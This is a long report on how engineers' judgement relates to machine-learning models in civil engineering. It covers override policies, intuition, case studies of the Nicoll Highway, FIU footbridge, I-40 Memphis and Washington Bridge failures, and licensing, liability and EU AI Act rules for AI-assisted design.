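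In the radiology experiment, giving each case to either the system or a radiologist worked better than having the radiologist use the system's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best allocation based on how the radiologists actually behaved. For one common finding, when missed diagnoses were weighted heavily, the best policy left about half the cases to the system alone and sent most of the rest to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. An owner could similarly accept the model's answer when its confidence is high and the structure lies within its range of validity, and give the other cases to an engineer without the model's figure. The engineer's answers would then also be a fair test of the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a related safeguard for power grids,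 in which the system warns the operator in advance when its confidence is low, so the operator has time to take over.

### When intuition deserves trust

An engineer is justified in overruling the model only when her judgement on that point is more reliable than the model's prediction. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders whose intuition often works, set out to argue and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is a form of recognition. It deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

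The conditions apply to tasks, not to people, so the same engineer can deserve trust on one question and not on another.

| Task | Reliable cues | Prompt feedback | Trust in unaided intuition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling silt from clay by hand | Yes | Laboratory result within days | High |
| Forecasting settlement during construction | Partly | Survey readings every week | Moderate, and rising as readings arrive |
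| Finding fatigue cracks | Yes, at known details | Rarely, since nobody reports a missed crack | Low unless a practical test shows otherwise |
| Estimating a foundation's capacity | Partly, since sites differ | Almost never, since owners do not load foundations to failure | Low |
| Judging how close a bridge is to collapse | Sometimes | A few times in a career at most | Low |

The evidence is broadly consistent with the table. Kahneman and Klein quote a list of occupations with real expertise that includes soil judges, who classify soil by sight and touch. At Purdue, years of experience did not help inspectors find cracks, and at Ballina, practitioners were not clearly better than students at predicting the footing's capacity.

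Kahneman and Klein think a fire commander's sense that a burning building is about to collapse probably deserves trust. Burning buildings give early signs, and a commander sees many fires. But they mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structure had lost some of its heat shielding, a situation none of them had had the opportunity to learn. A bridge engineer judging the risk of collapse is nearly always in the same position as those firefighters. Her feedback can also mislead her. If she closes ten bridges that would have stood, she will see no collapses, which looks like success.

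Engineers and machine-learning models both have few examples of collapse to learn from, so neither has much of a record of predicting it. When they disagree about whether a bridge will collapse, the decision should rest on mechanics, measurements and a margin for error.

An engineer's sense that something is odd deserves more weight than her numerical estimate. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise, but people are bad at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. Unease about the ground is therefore a good reason to order a borehole but a poor reason to change the predicted settlement from 140 mm to 100 mm.

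### Overrides with written reasons

An override is a person's decision to set aside a model's output. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and engineers override it 80 times. If 50 overrides correct an error and 30 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the total falls to 80 errors. If those numbers are reversed, it rises to 120. When a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally serious, overriding reduces the harm only if more than half of the overrides are right. A firm cannot know whether its overrides help unless it records every one and later finds out what the right answer was.

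A missed deficiency and an unnecessary analysis seldom cost the same. Suppose a refined analysis costs €20,000 and prevents a loss of €1 million if the bridge is deficient. The analysis is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a deficiency exceeds 2%. An engineer therefore needs only a modest suspicion to override the model when it passes a bridge, but has to be more than 98% sure the bridge is sound to dismiss a warning. It would be sensible to let any engineer override the model towards caution with a one-line reason, and to require a second engineer and new evidence to override a warning.

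A useful reason for overriding the model identifies either information the model lacked, such as a repair missing from the records, or a check that its output failed. It should also state what later observation would show the override was wrong. Writing only "engineering judgement" gives others nothing to check and will be of little help if legal responsibility for the decision is questioned.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) uses such records to follow nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them and others almost none. Where a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, radiologist and tool both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans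 done within 30 days. Some of those overrides were presumably wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots, and not every patient had another scan. The fall in the override rate is also ambiguous, because the radiologists may have learned when the tool was right or may have developed automation bias.

A choice between accepting and overriding the model may be too narrow. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool for power-grid control rooms that gives operators the evidence for and against several courses of action instead of one recommendation. They report no results on whether operators make better decisions with it. For the embankment, a similar tool might list the evidence and assumptions behind the 140 mm figure, so the engineer would know where to drill.

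### Taking the safer answer or getting more data

Acting on the worse of two predictions is quick and easy to defend. It suits temporary measures, such as a weight limit on a bridge awaiting inspection, but gets expensive as a permanent policy. If two unbiased settlement predictions each have an error of ± 20 mm, the higher one will be too high by 11 mm on average when the errors are independent, and by 5 mm when their correlation is 0.8. Each additional model or reviewer increases the average overestimate.

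False alarms accumulate in the same way in yes-or-no screening. If a model wrongly flags 10% of an owner's 980 sound bridges, the owner has 98 false alarms. If an engineer also wrongly flags 10% of the 980, independently of the model, and the owner acts on either flag, the total rises to 186.

The rule also gives less protection than it appears to. The safer prediction for the embankment is 140 mm, which is below the limit of 150 mm, so an engineer who compares only these numbers will approve a design with a 31% chance of damaging the main. If both predictions share an error, the safer one may still be too low. Sometimes neither answer is safer in every respect, as with the soil stiffness for the offshore conductor.

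Collecting more data is best when the result could change the decision and the work can wait. Suppose the contractor builds a short trial section, and its settlement readings give a new forecast for the whole embankment with an independent error of ± 10 mm. Combining this forecast with the correlated average of 120 ± 19 mm reduces the standard deviation to 9 mm, whatever the new forecast is. If it were 105 mm, damage to the main would be very unlikely. If it were 140 mm, the chance of damage would be about 5%, and the owner might decide to move the main.

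### Whether judgement is beyond machines

Each of these rules gives the engineer some role, but people disagree about whether that role will always be necessary. Rustell argues that AI cannot replace judgement in unfamiliar situations, in defining the problem, in weighing competing values, or in decisions that depend on knowing how contractors behave and what goes wrong on site. On this view, these limits come from the nature of the tasks, so better technology will not remove them.

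The opposing argument is that judgement consists largely of patterns, and that a model can learn patterns nobody has written down. Dawes gives the strongest early evidence. Researchers fitted simple formulas to experts' past decisions, without using the actual outcomes or requiring the experts to explain their method, and then applied the formulas to new cases. The formulas were usually more accurate than the experts whose decisions they were fitted to. In one study this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. The usual explanation is that a formula applies an expert's way of weighing evidence consistently, while the expert can be distracted or inconsistent.

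Kahneman and Klein describe a case in which researchers recovered experts' tacit knowledge without a model. Nurses in a neonatal unit could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, but could not say how. The researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature, then used the list to train new nurses. So a judgement may still be possible to explain even when the expert who made it cannot do so.

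Neither case answers the question for engineering. Dawes's experts worked from a short list of numbers someone else had chosen, and a formula that reproduces experts' judgements also reproduces any bias they share. Taking Rustell's claims separately is more useful.

The claim about site context is mostly about missing information. Neither a model with no record of the old service trench nor an engineer who has not worked on a similar site can allow for it. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI lacked the patients' histories because of privacy law and the labour of preparing them, not because a machine could make no use of them. If a firm gave a model its site diaries and accounts of past ground problems, the model might well flag a possible trench. Experienced engineers would then have an advantage only in what nobody records, which is still a great deal on a building site.

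Yang and Wang found that the best language models now reject mechanics problems that contain a planted contradiction, which weakens the claim that AI cannot question the problem it is given. In those tests, however, the flaw was in the text, whereas nothing in the calculations of Ralph Peck's engineers contradicted the unrealistic movement limit they had accepted.

The argument from values is stronger, though it has little to do with ability. Being able to predict someone's decision does not give a model, or an engineer, the right to make it for them. A model could learn from a dam owner's past decisions how much the owner will pay to reduce a risk, and might predict the next decision very well. But the people who live below the dam also have an interest in that decision, and they may object to the past choices the model learned from.

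A firm could test the claim about context directly, using files from finished projects, some of which had unexpected ground conditions. It would remove everything written after those conditions were discovered, then ask a model and engineers who had not worked on the projects where they would investigate further and why. Comparing how many of the unexpected conditions each found, and how many unnecessary boreholes each proposed, would show how much of the instinct in Rustell's story a model can already match from the files alone. The engineers could then visit some of the sites, and any improvement in their score would measure what the files leave out.

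## Failures and near misses in which judgement was decisive

After a structural failure, investigators can often establish what the engineers calculated, measured and told each other before anyone knew the outcome. Two of the four cases here, in Singapore and Florida, ended in fatal collapses. In the other two, on the Mississippi and in Rhode Island, someone noticed a broken part and officials closed the bridge before it could collapse. There is no sign that a machine-learning model played a role in any of the four.

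### Nicoll Highway, Singapore, 2004

On 20 April 2004, an 80 m length of a deep excavation for Singapore's underground railway collapsed, killing four workers and bringing down part of the six-lane Nicoll Highway. Two concrete walls about 20 m apart held back soft marine clay, and steel struts held the walls apart. *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse* (Ng, 2021) gives the clay's strength as 20 to 40 kPa and the planned depth as 33 m. The contractor had reached about 30 m and installed nine of the ten levels of struts. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) reports that earlier railway excavations in Singapore's reclaimed land had reached only 18 to 20 m, and that nobody had dug this deep in soft clay before.

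The designers used PLAXIS, which can either take a clay's undrained strength as an input (Method B) or calculate it from the drained strength properties (Method A). They used Method A, which the program's manual had recommended. Soft clay tends to shrink when it shears. If the water in it can't escape, the water pressure rises instead, the grains press less firmly on each other and the clay gets weaker. The simple soil model used with Method A leaves this out, so it overestimated the strength by about 18%.

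An error of 18% in strength looks tolerable, and it barely changes the pressure on the back of the wall. Suppose the clay has a true strength of 30 kPa and weighs 16 kN/m³. At a depth of 20 m, the pressure pushing the wall inwards is roughly the weight of the soil above less twice the strength:

16 × 20 − 2 × 30 = 260 kPa.

With the strength 18% too high, this pressure becomes 249 kPa, only 4% lower. But if the excavation is 10 m deep, the clay on the inside can push back with 16 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 220 kPa, and the error raises that to 231 kPa. The wall has to carry the difference, which falls from 40 to 18 kPa. Endicott also puts the error in force at 4% for a single stage of digging, and reports that the errors built up over the stages until the calculated wall movement was about half what Method B would have given.

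The second design error was in the connections between the struts and the walers, the horizontal beams that spread the struts' force along the wall. Laboratory tests after the collapse showed that even perfectly made connections had about half the capacity they should have had, and lost most of it abruptly once they yielded. These connections failed first, and the wall was too weak to withstand the loss of the ninth level of struts.

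The instruments had recorded warning signs for weeks. The wall moved past its alarm level, and the project team relaxed the level twice, each time justifying the change with a back-analysis, a calculation that adjusts the soil properties until the results match the measurements. Assuming weaker clay reproduced the wall's largest movement but not its curvature, and the wall was bending so sharply that it had yielded. Weaker clay should also have pushed harder on the struts, yet the measured strut forces were falling. A back-analysis that used all the readings would have shown that something was wrong with the struts.

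The strut forces triggered no alarm because the alarm limits were set only for excessive force. Crews were supposed to jack each strut to 75% of its design force. At the ninth level, the force fell within an hour to about 15% of the design force and never exceeded 35%. The seventh level had lost its force in the same way about two months before the collapse, and the eighth about one month before.

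About three months before the collapse, a university professor advising the Land Transport Authority, which owned the railway, pointed out that Method A was wrong for this clay. The designers replied that movements measured nearby supported their method. The authority's senior technical staff agreed with the professor, but senior managers took no action. On the last morning, workers found walers buckling at the ninth level. The site engineer checked the computerised monitoring, saw forces below the alarm levels and was reassured. Crews tried to strengthen the walers with concrete, but then the eighth level began to buckle. The excavation had collapsed by about three in the afternoon.

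Tunnels & Tunnelling's *Inquiry blasts lax site and design* reports that the committee of inquiry concluded the Nicoll Highway collapse could have been prevented. Singapore raised the safety factors for deep temporary excavations to match those for permanent works and required independent design checks. According to Create's *The construction failures that caused the Nicoll Highway collapse*, the new rules also require designers to consider the loss of a whole level of struts. The building regulator called for a check on every use of PLAXIS.

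PLAXIS is a physics-based model, but a learned model could have helped with the monitoring, because strut forces arrived every hour and an elastic strut should take more force as the walls move together. Even a straight line fitted to strut force and wall movement would have revealed the falling forces. But a model trained on this site's own records might have learned from the seventh and eighth levels that struts normally lose force. One trained on the designers' simulations would have reproduced the 18% error, and neither would have accounted for how weak the connections were. An alarm set at a lower limit on strut force needs no training data and would have gone off within an hour.

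The observational method requires action when readings reach a trigger level, but the team changed the level to suit the readings.

### The Florida International University footbridge, 2018

The footbridge in Miami was a concrete truss with a single row of diagonal members down the middle. OSHA's *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019) gives the span as about 174 feet (53 m) and the weight as about 930 tons. Crews cast it beside the road and moved it into place on 10 March. Five days later it fell onto the road, which was open to traffic, and killed six people. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, traced the cause to one joint.

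At the north end, a sloping member pushed down and outwards on the deck. Builders had cast it onto hardened concrete, so only friction, bond and the steel bars crossing the joint kept it from sliding off. The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had several computer models of the bridge, which gave different values for the sliding force.

| Analysis | Sliding force at the joint |
| --- | --- |
| FIGG's models used for the design | under 1,000 kips (4,400 kN) |
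| FIGG's model of the finished bridge | about 2,000 kips (8,900 kN) |
| Four federal models made after the collapse | 1,806 to 1,846 kips (8,000 to 8,200 kN) |

FIGG designed the joint for the low figure, and the NTSB could not find out why. The firm also overestimated the joint's resistance by multiplying the weight pressing down on it by 1.25. That weight helps the joint resist sliding, so a cautious designer assumes a little less of it than expected. The joint needed nearly 18 square inches of steel across it but had only 4.8.

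Louis Berger, the independent reviewer that FIGG hired, should have caught this. The firm first offered to check the bridge, including its joints, for $110,000, then cut the price to $61,000 and the time from ten weeks to seven. It checked the finished bridge as a whole but not the joints or the stages of construction. Florida's transport department had never qualified the firm for such work, though the department's website wrongly listed it as qualified.

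The project's inspection consultant reported cracks in the span on 13 February. The first crack at this joint appeared on 24 February, with a loud noise, as crews removed the supports in the casting yard. The cracks grew markedly on 10 March after crews set the span on its piers and released the tensioned steel rods inside the sloping member. By the end they were more than 16 mm wide, over 40 times the 0.4 mm that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

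On 12 March the contractor sent FIGG photographs and described some of the cracks as large and worrying. FIGG answered the next morning, "We do not see this as a safety issue." It repeated this to the state transport department and the contractor, who passed it on to the firm that was to tighten the rods. That firm had asked whether the designer should analyse the cracks first. By the morning of 15 March, people on the project had heard the same assurance half a dozen times, but it always originated with one design team. FIGG's lead engineer inspected the joint that morning, remarked that the cracks looked worse than in the photographs, and then told a meeting that there was no safety concern. The inspection consultant asked for a review of the repair plan before work began, but nobody closed the road.

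FIGG's remedy was to tighten the rods again. The cracks had grown when crews released them, so reversing the step seemed reasonable, but cracked concrete and stretched steel do not recover. The member sloped at 32° to the deck. A rod carrying 280 kips therefore pressed the joint together with

280 × sin 32° ≈ 148 kips

and pushed it sideways with

280 × cos 32° ≈ 237 kips.

The bridge fell just after the crew finished tightening the rods. Tightening them added both friction and push, and the added friction could outweigh the added push only if the friction factor were above 1.6. Designers normally assume 1.0 or less for concrete cast against hardened concrete. That was reason enough to doubt that tightening would help, although it does not explain why releasing the rods had made the cracks worse.

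AASHTO Journal's *NTSB* reports that the NTSB's chairman listed "poor engineering judgment" among the causes, along with the design errors and the inadequate review. The board recommended requiring the lead designer, the inspection consultant, the design-and-build firm or the local agency responsible for the bridge to close the road immediately and support the bridge's full weight when structural cracks first appear during construction. Florida now requires its transport department to review the design of any such project over a state road.

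The NTSB's account gives no indication that a learned model was used. A crack detector would have added little, since everyone involved had seen the cracks. Software that compared photographs from one day to the next might have made their growth harder to dismiss. Instruments tracked the span's twist and deflection during the move, and afterwards its overall shape was almost the same as before. Nobody had measured strain at the joint that failed, so a model trained on the twist and deflection readings would probably have wrongly classed the bridge as healthy.

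A present-day language model might have helped more a year earlier, at the design stage. FIGG's own files contained two figures for the same joint that differed by a factor of two, and a program told to compare them could have flagged the discrepancy so that engineers could settle which figure governed. It could not have checked everything, because FIGG had documented the stage at which the bridge fell in less detail than any other. Any database would also contain few comparable designs, because the bridge was an unusual concrete truss. The failure on 15 March was mainly one of authority, because even a correct warning would have needed someone willing to stop the traffic.

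### The I-40 bridge at Memphis, 2021

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi. Each of its two arches pushes outwards at its ends, and a pair of steel box girders ties the ends together. According to The Waterways Journal, the old design had so little redundancy that a complete break in one tie girder could have dropped the bridge into the river. Inspectors therefore had to examine the girders from within arm's reach every year.

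The crack began in a factory weld, probably within hours of welding, according to the forensic engineers Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021). It stayed the same for years, then grew in three sudden steps. The first was on the inside face of the box, where an ordinary inspection could not find it. An ultrasonic inspection in 1982 had also missed the weld crack, Arkansas Business reports. After a later step, the crack was plainly visible from outside. It appears in photographs from as early as 2016, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*, and in a drone video from May 2019.

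Nobody reported the fracture until 11 May 2021, when inspectors from an engineering firm noticed it and officials closed the bridge the same day. ARDOT, the Arkansas transport department, dismissed the employee who had carried out the 2019 and 2020 inspections. He had apparently missed the crack in five annual inspections, according to The Evening Times' *Bridge crack study concluded*. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that he said safety problems with the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the crack, but ARDOT rejected this explanation.

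One person led all five inspections, so whatever kept him from seeing the crack the first time probably did so again. If five inspectors each had the 65% average detection rate measured at Purdue, and their misses were independent, all five would miss a crack only about once in 200 times. Arkansas now rotates its inspectors at least every other year, which directly addresses this weakness. The state's own review also blamed the management of the inspection programme, and two senior engineers retired on the day the department published it. According to WREG, a Memphis television station, the review recommended having a registered engineer on site when inspectors examine major bridges.

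The bridge stayed closed until the start of August. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* estimates that the closure cost the trucking industry $2.4 million a day, which comes to about $200 million. The judgement on 11 May to close it was still clearly right, because a fracture had already run through much of a member whose failure could have brought down the span.

Of the four cases, this is the one where a learned model could have helped most, although neither the forensic report nor the press coverage mentions one. The pictures existed for up to five years, and such models are best at finding visible cracks in pictures. Suppose a survey had produced 10,000 images and a detector had wrongly flagged 1% of them. An engineer could have checked the 100 or so flagged images in an afternoon and might have found the fracture among them. A detector could not have found the first break, which was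 hidden inside the box, and it could have found the visible fracture only in pictures of the right place. The 2019 drone footage came from a separate contractor's inspection, and somebody would have had to think of running a crack detector on it. The crack is also much easier to find in old photographs now that its location is known.

### The Washington Bridge, Rhode Island, 2023

The Washington Bridge carries Interstate 195 between Providence and East Providence. Part of the westbound bridge works like a seesaw. Concrete beams rest on a pier, with traffic and the neighbouring span weighing down the long end of each beam and steel rods holding down the other. If the rods break, a beam tips when the weight on its long end is large enough, so an engineer needs to calculate the balance of moments about the pier.

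Inspectors had rated the bridge as poor, most recently in July 2023, but a bridge can stay open with a poor rating. In December 2023 an engineer working on its repair saw that some of the rods had broken, and the state closed the westbound side within days. Engineers then found further deterioration in the concrete beams and their steel tendons, and in March 2024 the state decided to demolish and replace the bridge. It later sued firms that had inspected or worked on the bridge, alleging that they had failed to recognise how important the rods were. The firms may be able to rebut this claim.

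The engineer made the bridge safer by recognising what a small broken part meant for the stability of the whole structure. Condition ratings do not show this, because one number covers the entire superstructure. A model trained to forecast ratings would have predicted "poor", which everyone already knew. A detector that compared photographs of the rods from successive inspections could have found a break earlier, but only if inspectors had photographed the rods regularly, which they would have done only if someone had already marked them as critical. There is no indication that anyone used such a model on the bridge.

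### Learned models in documented failures

Investigators do not appear to have found that a learned model contributed to any documented structural or construction failure. This is weak evidence that such models are safe. Engineers have used them on real structures for only a few years, whereas the crack at Memphis went unnoticed for nearly half a century. Nobody has counted how many decisions have relied on them, so we cannot infer a failure rate from the absence of known failures. A model's part in a failure could also go unrecorded. Because the photographs still existed, investigators at Memphis could show that people had overlooked the crack. If a program had screened those photographs and reported nothing, the investigators would have learned of its error only if someone had kept its output.

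The Nicoll Highway collapse is probably the closest precedent, because engineers could make the same two mistakes with a machine-learning model. The designers followed a manual's recommendation when using a program whose soil model did not suit their clay, and a site engineer trusted a monitoring screen because it showed no alarm.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The warnings look clearer in hindsight. Endicott recalls that early press reports blamed the Singapore collapse on a gas explosion, and that specialists in technical journals proposed that the clay at the base had failed, but later withdrew that explanation. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* matches the measured wall movements and strut forces well, but it uses high-quality soil tests that became available only after the inquiry. Like the Class C predictions at Ballina,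 it shows that the behaviour can be explained afterwards, which is easier than predicting it.

Bridges, Gallage and Xia (2026), in *The perception and communication of geotechnical risk*, asked construction professionals, mostly in Australia, about ground-related incidents in their careers. The respondents described 186 incidents and said that they or the project's geotechnical engineer had foreseen the outcome in only about a quarter of them. Hindsight may have inflated that share, since people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. The respondents were also self-selected. The survey leaves out problems that engineers foresaw and prevented, so it can't show how often their foresight works.

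All four cases also come from a list of disasters and headlines. Each had a warning sign, but that does not reveal how often the same sign means nothing. Suppose one deep excavation in 1,000 collapses, every collapse follows a breached alarm level, and 10% of the excavations that stand also breach one. Then

P(collapse | breach) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.01.

About 99 of every 100 breaches would lead to nothing, so an engineer who dismissed them all would nearly always be right but would eventually be responsible for a collapse. A 1% chance of killing several people justifies stopping work for a day to find out why the wall is moving, but not abandoning the excavation.

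The same goes for cracks in concrete, most of which are harmless. To measure how well engineers identify the cracks that matter, someone would have to collect records of many cracks that engineers judged safe, including all those that did turn out to be safe. Singapore's check on every use of PLAXIS was a chance to collect similar evidence on Method A. A count of the excavations that had the same error but did not collapse would show how much of the collapse was due to the soil model, and how much to the connections and the people who raised the alarm levels.

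## Signing off the decision and keeping engineers competent

On the morning the Miami footbridge fell, several firms were relying on one design team's assurance that it was safe. Every structure needs someone to give that assurance. A machine-learning model can't, because it can't be sued or lose a licence. In the United States, a licensed engineer gives the assurance by putting her seal, a personal stamp, on the drawings or report.

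### Responsible charge

An American engineer may seal only work that she had in her "responsible charge", a term whose definitions are settled law. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, gives the definition in the model law for state licensing as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. Maryland's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refers to engineering that requires initiative, professional skill and independent judgment.

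The rules are less clear about how much of the work an engineer may leave to a model. In NSPE's view, an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them is not in responsible charge. By that definition, an engineer who only checks a retaining wall design produced entirely by a program is not in responsible charge either, however thorough the check. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) is less strict. It treats AI as one more software tool, which engineers may use if they oversee it and review its outputs. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate.

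North Carolina's wording is stricter. The licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to oversee all the data that go into the model and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. This is more workable if it means reaching the same engineering conclusion by another method, because requiring the same number by hand would rule out nearly every learned model. For the Swiss frame bridges, the engineer could run the finite-element analysis that the network approximates. For a damage alarm based on a year of vibration records, an inspection may be the only other method.

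An engineer who uses a model to screen 1,000 bridges can't personally decide on each one, but she can choose the threshold, define the model's range of validity and audit the unflagged bridges. Doing so gives her direct control of the procedure. No board appears to have ruled on whether it also gives her responsible charge of the 883 bridges that nobody looked at.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* considers an invented case in which an engineer whose mentor has retired uses AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of plans. The engineer checks the report carefully against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client finds that dimensions are misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations are missing. The society's ethics board accepted the use of the drafting tool in itself, but held that the engineer had not kept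 responsible charge of the plans. It also objected to the engineer uploading the client's data without permission. The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. In the discussion, the board treats AI's contribution as something the engineer should have acknowledged, but in the conclusion it finds no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

### What professional bodies ask for

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) gives no procedure, but it firmly states that AI cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer and cannot be held accountable. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers takes the same position on AI. In 2025, NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, issued a more detailed statement. It calls for engineers to check AI outputs independently before using them, and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions.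 The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) relays the NCEES statement to the state's engineers and reminds them that Idaho has not made it law.

Britain has no general licence to practise engineering, so an engineer's duties there come mainly from contracts, negligence law and safety legislation. Neither the Institution of Civil Engineers nor the Institution of Structural Engineers appears to have a formal policy comparable to ASCE's. The Institution of Civil Engineers has published Rustell's article, which is a personal opinion, and the Institution of Structural Engineers has concentrated on digital tools in general. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes the latter institution's review of more than 900 confidential reports on structural safety, of which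 43% involved digital processes. Calculation accounted for 22% of all reports, building information modelling (shared digital models of a structure) for 13% and monitoring for 8%. The figures don't separate learned models from other software. They also don't show that digital work is riskier than work on paper, since most engineering work is now digital.

Firms that want more practical guidance can start from the sample AI policy that NCSEA, the American structural engineers' council, offers through its foundation. The European Council of Civil Engineers announced a common position on the ethical use of AI in *ECCE adopts the AIDE Position Paper on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Engineering* (2026).

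### Following or rejecting a model in court

Naser (2025) points out in *The Engineer's Dilemma* that position statements are not law, but a court may treat them as evidence of good practice. Even in Idaho, an engineer who skipped the independent check that NCEES recommends might have to explain why. Naser, an engineer, found little case law on learned models in engineering and argues mostly by analogy with other software and other professions. *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (Plevris and Hosamo, 2025) uses eight fictional cases.

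| Question | Likely answer | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers to the licensing board for a sealed design? | The engineer who sealed it | Settled in the United States |
| What standard of care applies? | That of a reasonably careful engineer in the same position | Settled |
| Does a model's advice excuse a design below the code minimum? | No | Established principle, apparently untested with a learned model |
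| Is it negligent to follow a model that turns out to be wrong? | Only if a careful engineer would have seen the problem | Conjecture |
| Is it negligent to reject a model that turns out to be right? | Perhaps, once such models are standard practice | Conjecture |
| Is the software company liable without having been careless? | Perhaps, if a court treats the software as a product | Unsettled |

If a design program underestimates how much the loads on a floor can vary, Naser expects a court to ask whether the engineer should have foreseen this weakness in the training data. She would find it hard to argue that she couldn't have foreseen it if she had used the model outside its range of validity, and much easier if the model had passed a proper test on similar structures. She would also have to explain the method. Federal judges admit expert evidence only if it rests on reliable methods, under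 a rule that the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert* and extended to engineers in *Kumho Tire*. It is unclear whether a particular learned model would meet this standard, but a model that nobody can test or explain would be a poor defence.

The legal case against an engineer who rejected a model is more speculative. Naser notes that finite-element analysis was once new and that courts now treat it as standard practice. If learned models also become standard, ignoring one could eventually count as careless. A rejected warning in a firm's files is a more immediate danger, because American court rules let each side demand the other's internal documents. Courts see only the rejected warnings that were followed by a loss, not the many false alarms that engineers rightly dismissed. This gives engineers a legal incentive to act on every warning, even when that means needless analysis. A firm can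 defend itself better if it can show how its earlier overrides turned out.

A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it took care, whereas an engineer providing a service is usually liable only if negligent. Courts could treat software sold to many firms as either a product or a service. Until they decide, Naser recommends contracts that state who is responsible for the data, the model and the checks, and insurance that expressly covers a model's errors. Courts typically refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse gross negligence.

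Building codes seldom mention machine-learning models, but some accept any method that can be shown to be as safe as the prescribed one. Naser proposes that an engineer who wants to use a model under such a code should notify the authority, submit evidence from benchmarks and tests, and have independent experts review that evidence. The engineer would need new approval if the developer later retrained the model on materially different data. No authority is bound to follow this procedure.

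### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on those who supply and use "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure part of that list covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list bridges, buildings or railways in their own right.

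Whether a model counts as a safety component therefore depends largely on its use. A system that closes lanes when a bridge's sensors indicate damage could plausibly count as one in road traffic. A program that finds cracks in photographs of an office block probably would not. A model that ranks road bridges for further analysis is harder to classify. The amended definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and an owner could argue either way about whether that covers a ranking that an engineer reviews.

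The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system can be high-risk even if a person, such as an engineer, is involved, because its classification depends on its intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

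Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) consider the legal meaning of this requirement still unclear.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

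### What a decision record should hold

North Carolina's board expects engineers to keep records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation. Naser would add the model's settings, the dates of its training data and a log of later changes. Software can store most of this automatically, but the engineer has to write down what she expected before she saw the output, which inputs she chose by judgement, and her reasons if she set the output aside. In *Making safety-based decisions and learning from mistakes*, written for the Institution of Structural Engineers' safety panel, Farrell adds that if a decision depends on certain conditions, the people carrying it out must know them.

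The embankment beside the water main can serve as an example. Suppose the engineer ordered two boreholes to find out why the model predicted more settlement than she did. Her record, with invented details, might read:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Build to the full height of 4 m without moving the water main |
| Model | Settlement model 2.3, trained on 212 embankments; output file saved |
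| Measured inputs | Six cone tests and the surveyed ground level |
| Inputs chosen by judgement | Compressibility of the clay, from two similar sites nearby |
| My estimate before seeing the output | 100 ± 20 mm, assuming the soft layer stops short of the embankment |
| Model's output | 140 ± 20 mm |
| Checks | Inputs lie within the range of validity; a hand calculation gives 100 mm without the soft layer and 135 mm with it |
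| Disagreement | The model extends the soft layer under the embankment |
| Reason for override | Both new boreholes passed through the place where the layer should be and found none; the model cannot use borehole logs |
| Remaining risk | About 0.6% chance of exceeding the main's limit of 150 mm |
| Condition | Stop filling and reassess if settlement passes 70 mm before full height (expected: 50 mm) |
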